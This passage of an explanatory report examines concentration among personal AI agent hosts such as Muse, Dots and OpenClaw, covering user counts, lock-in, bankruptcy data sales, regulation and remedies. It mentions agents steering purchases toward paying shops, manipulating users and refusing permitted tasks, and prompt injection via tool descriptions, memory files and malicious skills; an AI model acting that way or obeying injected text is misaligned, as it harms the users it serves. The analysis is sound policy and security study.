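| Hosting companies, both directories | 76 | 5,460 to 6,120 |
| Networks, official registry only | 20 | About 2,750 |

Even the lowest figure is high, but 20 servers are too few to describe a market. A Cloudflare address also doesn't prove that Cloudflare runs the server, because the company relays traffic for servers hosted elsewhere. Sohail collected the data in June 2025, before Muse, Dots or OpenClaw existed.

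The study also found that 63 of the 76 servers, including 53 of Smithery's 56, required a login before listing their tools. Logins protect users' accounts, but they also keep out researchers who want to check the tools. An agent reads a tool's description when it connects, and that description can contain a prompt injection. Sohail could scan only seven servers and found nothing malicious in them, but with so small a sample, up to 35% of such servers could still be malicious (at 95% confidence). Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions, which would let anyone check them without an account.

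A much larger survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that logins were less common. The team used internet-wide search engines instead of directories and identified 7,973 working servers, about 41% of which had no login. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The team also tested 119 servers that had a login and found at least one flaw in each.

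### Counting users

Mark Zuckerberg told investors on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that a quarter of them use it daily. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives lower weekly figures from Meta's internal data. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a number for Dots. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers, which is at best a rough upper limit on the number of Dots users.

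| Agent | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Over 10 million | People who have set it up |
| Muse | Over 4 million | People who use it in some way each week |
| Muse | Over 3 million | People who give it at least one prompt a week |
| Muse | About 2.5 million | People who use it daily |
| Dots | Not published | |
| OpenClaw | 63,070 | Installations visible to a scan on March 31 |
| OpenClaw | 1.2 million | Weekly downloads in late February |

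These numbers measure different things. Someone who tried Muse once in September counts among the 10 million. One OpenClaw installation can run several agents, and one person can use all three products. Even "active" is ambiguous for an agent that works without being asked. About a million people use Muse each week without giving it a prompt, perhaps because they only read what it sends them. OpenAI switches Dots on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, so a count of people who have Dots could include employees who have never used it.

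The HHI depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose Muse has 4 million weekly users, the only alternatives are Dots and self-hosting, and each self-hoster counts as a separate host.

| Dots users | Self-hosters | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 million | About 3,950 |
| 20 million | 1 million | About 6,660 |
| 4 million | 10 million | About 990 |

Published counts of OpenClaw installations suggest there are far fewer than ten million self-hosters, so the market is probably concentrated if it consists only of these products. Including other companies' agents, such as Perplexity's, would lower the concentration index, but a regulator would first have to decide whether they belong to the same market.

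### What a host can do with its position

A host can make it hard to leave by keeping what the agent has learned. After a year, Maria's agent may have recorded that she avoids early trains, which hotels she disliked and how she writes to her landlord. If she can't take this with her, a new agent has to learn it again. OpenClaw stores its memory in text files that she can copy. OpenAI's Dots give users less control. *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026) reports that users cannot delete individual memories. This shows that OpenAI decides what users may do with their agent's memory, though it doesn't prove that they can't export it.

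Hosts can also charge businesses for access to their users. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and collect a fee from businesses when the agent helps them make a sale. Shopping is Muse's most common use, and Osmonbekov puts the average purchase at over $200. Meta hasn't announced the fee, but a 5% fee would earn it $10 on a $200 purchase. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's other apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American. Earning even $300 a year from a user would take 30 such purchases, so Meta would have good reason to raise the fee or encourage people to buy more.

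The fee also gives Meta a reason to steer purchases. If two shops sell the same suitcase and only one pays Meta, Meta earns more when Muse picks that one. Comparison websites have the same incentive, but they usually show a list, whereas an agent may show Maria only its choice. Nobody seems to have shown that Muse favours paying shops. A researcher could test this by using many new accounts to ask Muse for the same products and checking whether it picks paying shops more often than price and quality would explain. For now such agents have limited influence, since 송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments below 1%.

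Setting the technical rules gives a host power over the companies that supply tools. Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and others. It would define how a customer's agent deals with a shop's agent. An open protocol could help small hosts, because their agents would no longer have to click through websites that might block them. But Meta could add terms that suit Muse, such as rules on what a shop must reveal about its stock. Businesses still have some bargaining power. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses fear losing their direct relationship with customers.

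Security requirements can also raise rivals' costs. Before an agent can use Maria's account at a service through OAuth, a common system for granting access without sharing a password, the agent's software usually has to be registered with that service. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 servers using OAuth let new software register automatically. The rest apparently required manual registration. Suppose a host needs 50 manual registrations at two hours each. Those 100 hours are negligible when spread over ten million users, but they come to six minutes per user for a host with 1,000. If Maria hosted only her own agent, she would spend two and a half working weeks on registration.

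A large host that wanted to exclude rivals could urge services to stop automatic registration, and could plausibly cite security as the reason. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this feature on 96.6% of the servers they tested. But they tested only servers that offered it, so their results don't show whether manual registration is safer. The protocol's designers now prefer a third method, in which the software points to a description of itself on the web. If this method proves secure, small hosts could avoid most of the manual work.

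### When a host goes bankrupt

A host that fails may try to sell its users' data. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, went bankrupt in 2026 and put its platform up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the planned sale included the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, along with IP addresses and risk scores the company had assigned to some users.

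The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Under the proposed contract, the buyer didn't have to keep the existing privacy protections and could pass user data on. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Many of them had already set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the draft contract.

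Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) disputes that the deal is a sale of data and says user information moves with the platform so that people keep their characters and chat histories. The sale no longer includes accounts of users under 18. A court hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8.

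Moving the data is better for many users than deleting it, since they would otherwise lose conversations they value. But users had no say in who bought it. The bid is less than $2 per adult US account, and that also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. A personal agent's records would be more revealing than most chats.

The risk that a host will fail is an argument for large hosts. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports a quarterly profit of $9.86 billion for Meta, so Meta is much less likely to go bankrupt than a new company with 1,000 customers. A large company can still close a product that disappoints it, though, and its users would then need a way to move their agent's memory elsewhere. Maria's OpenClaw files would survive the failure of any company if she had a backup.

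### Why a few large hosts might be acceptable

Running agents takes a lot of computing power, and large hosts can spread the cost of making them more efficient over many users. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient and is building capacity for over a billion people, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Some of the savings already seem to reach users. OpenAI cited better efficiency when it opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan in December, a move that *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents as competition with Meta.

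Switching agents may also be easier than switching email providers. Maria's bank, friends and shops all have her email address, and unless she owns the domain, she has to give them all a new one when she switches. Her agent works through accounts that she keeps. She could connect Dots to the same mailbox and calendar, run it beside Muse for a month and then close the one she likes less. Switching would be harder if agents had their own phone numbers or addresses that other people used to reach them.

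Competition between hosts for users protects businesses less than it protects users. If a customer uses only Muse, a shop can reach her agent only through Meta, even if OpenAI competes hard for users. Both hosts could offer free agents and recover the cost from shops. Suppose a shop sells half its suitcases through these agents and pays a $10 fee on each. Its average cost per suitcase rises by $5. If it adds that $5 to the price for everyone, Maria pays it even when she shops through her own OpenClaw agent.

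### Agents that work only for their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that competition between large companies is not enough. They distinguish platform agents, which a company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from agent advocates, which represent only the user. They expect platform agents to win by default, because the companies already have the users and the data, and need to earn back what they have spent on AI.

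They worry most that such an agent would know its user as well as a close friend does but work for somebody else. Advertisers today make statistical guesses about millions of people and mostly fail to persuade any one of them. An agent that has read Maria's mail for years could choose the moment and the argument most likely to persuade her. It could also decide what news she sees and enforce its maker's rules by refusing to do things she is entitled to do.

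An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine messages from several services, which would make each service easier to leave. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open models and computing power, because an advocate that uses a large company's model depends on that company's goodwill. Anthropic's 2026 changes to its subscription rules illustrate this problem.

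They admit that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, that a company selling advocates may later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They also accept that a decentralised system would be riskier and would need agent credentials and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud. They don't expect the clearinghouses to become new platforms, since each would do only one job. That seems optimistic, because Cloudflare's list of signed agents also does a fairly narrow job and still gives the company a lot of influence.

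Kapoor and colleagues call advocates, with proper safeguards, a "pareto improvement", meaning nobody would be worse off. This is too strong, because Meta would lose revenue and people who now get a free agent might have to pay for one. Kapoor and colleagues make a much more convincing case for offering users the choice. That case doesn't require everyone to host an agent at home, since they expect small companies to build most advocates.

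Privacy alone would not make a platform agent an advocate for its user. The planned version of Muse that Meta can't read would meet one of the paper's main demands, but it could still steer Maria to a shop that pays Meta, without Meta learning what she bought.

Schneier, a security expert, proposes a more limited change in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), which is to keep personal data in a store separate from any AI system. Maria would decide which agent could read which parts, see who had read them and withdraw permission later. Different models could use the same store, so she could change agents without starting again. Schneier also wants the store to prove that its data is accurate, for example to a bank considering a loan. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he works on such a system at the company Inrupt.

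A separate store would deal well with the memory problem but not with steering, and it couldn't make a host forget what its agent had already read. The store would also attract attackers. Schneier warns that attackers may change data as well as steal it, and one false entry could mislead every agent that Maria connects. People might also keep their stores with a few large companies, although a standard format would make those companies easier to leave.

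### What the authorities have done

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report and business guidance on agents in March 2026. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that consumer law applies to the actions of a company's AI agent just as it does to those of its staff, and that breaches can lead to fines. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on October 30 about how existing rules cover personal agents.

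British competition law could also apply to some of the conduct described above. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, a law firm's advice to businesses, lists favouring one's own services and restricting rival agents' access as possible abuses of a dominant position. But an authority would first have to show that a host is dominant, which is difficult when nobody publishes comparable user numbers.

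The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids some of this work by naming "gatekeepers" in advance and giving them fixed duties. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) listed seven gatekeepers, with 23 services between them. Meta is one of the seven because of services such as WhatsApp and Facebook. OpenAI isn't on the list, and none of the 23 services is a personal agent. The law would therefore constrain Google, Amazon or Meta when an outside agent tried to use one of their listed services, but it would not yet treat Muse or Dots as gatekeepers.

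Many respondents to the Digital Markets Act review wanted new duties for AI and cloud services. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing ones. In January the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android to other companies' services, which could matter a good deal for agents. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* mentions a consultation on what this should mean for AI services. If outside agents got the same access to a phone as Google's own, users would have a more realistic choice.

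Hogan Lovells, another law firm, concludes that none of the other EU laws fully covers the risks agents pose to competition. It notes that two Italian authorities disagree about whether the Digital Services Act applies to agents.

### Remedies and their security costs

Portable memory seems the easiest remedy to defend. Maria would have a right to download what her agent has learned, in a form that another agent can read. The security risks are manageable. The file could contain a planted instruction, so the new host should treat it as untrusted text and let her review it. A thief who got into her account could copy everything at once, but a day's delay and a warning to her phone would make that harder. The DMA already provides some useful experience, since the Commission counts more than 40 companies that use its data portability tools, most of them small or medium-sized.

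Even with portability, users may stay concentrated on a few hosts. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (Xavier, 2024) found that half of the active users in the Fediverse, a group of social networks that anyone can join by running a server, were on 20 of its 21,146 servers. Users of Mastodon, the most common software there, could move their profile and followers to another server but not their old posts. An agent's memory is more like the posts than the profile, so a portability right that covered only names and settings would achieve little. But even if most people stayed with Muse, the ability to leave could discourage Meta from treating them badly.

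A right to use an outside agent would help small hosts more. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could stop large platforms from blocking agents and perhaps require them to provide an official interface. The American ruling in Perplexity's favour doesn't go that far because it leaves Amazon free to set its own terms. An unconditional right would weaken security, because a shop couldn't turn away software that hides its identity or has been hijacked. A better rule would let the shop require agents to identify themselves and customers to confirm payments, but forbid it from refusing an agent merely because a competitor made it.

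Companies that keep lists of trusted agents, such as Cloudflare, could also be required to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. Most of this would weaken security little, although very detailed criteria might help attackers pass the checks. Minimum traffic requirements are harder to replace, because a list that admitted every new agent in full would be useless. But a new agent could start with a low limit, such as 20 requests a day at each site, and get a higher one after a period without complaints. Twenty requests would be enough for Maria's train ticket but of little use to spammers, unless they could register thousands of agents cheaply.

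The riskiest remedy would force hosts to accept any outside tool, because many tools could be malicious. Tech Policy Press' *Building trust infrastructure for agentic AI* cites estimates that as many as 20% of the skills on ClawHub and similar collections are malicious. Even if the share were 12%, a user who installed five skills at random would have a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Hosts therefore need the power to refuse tools, even though they could misuse it against competitors. Regulators could require hosts to apply the same published security tests to their own tools and everyone else's, and let an independent laboratory repeat the tests when a tool maker disputes the result.
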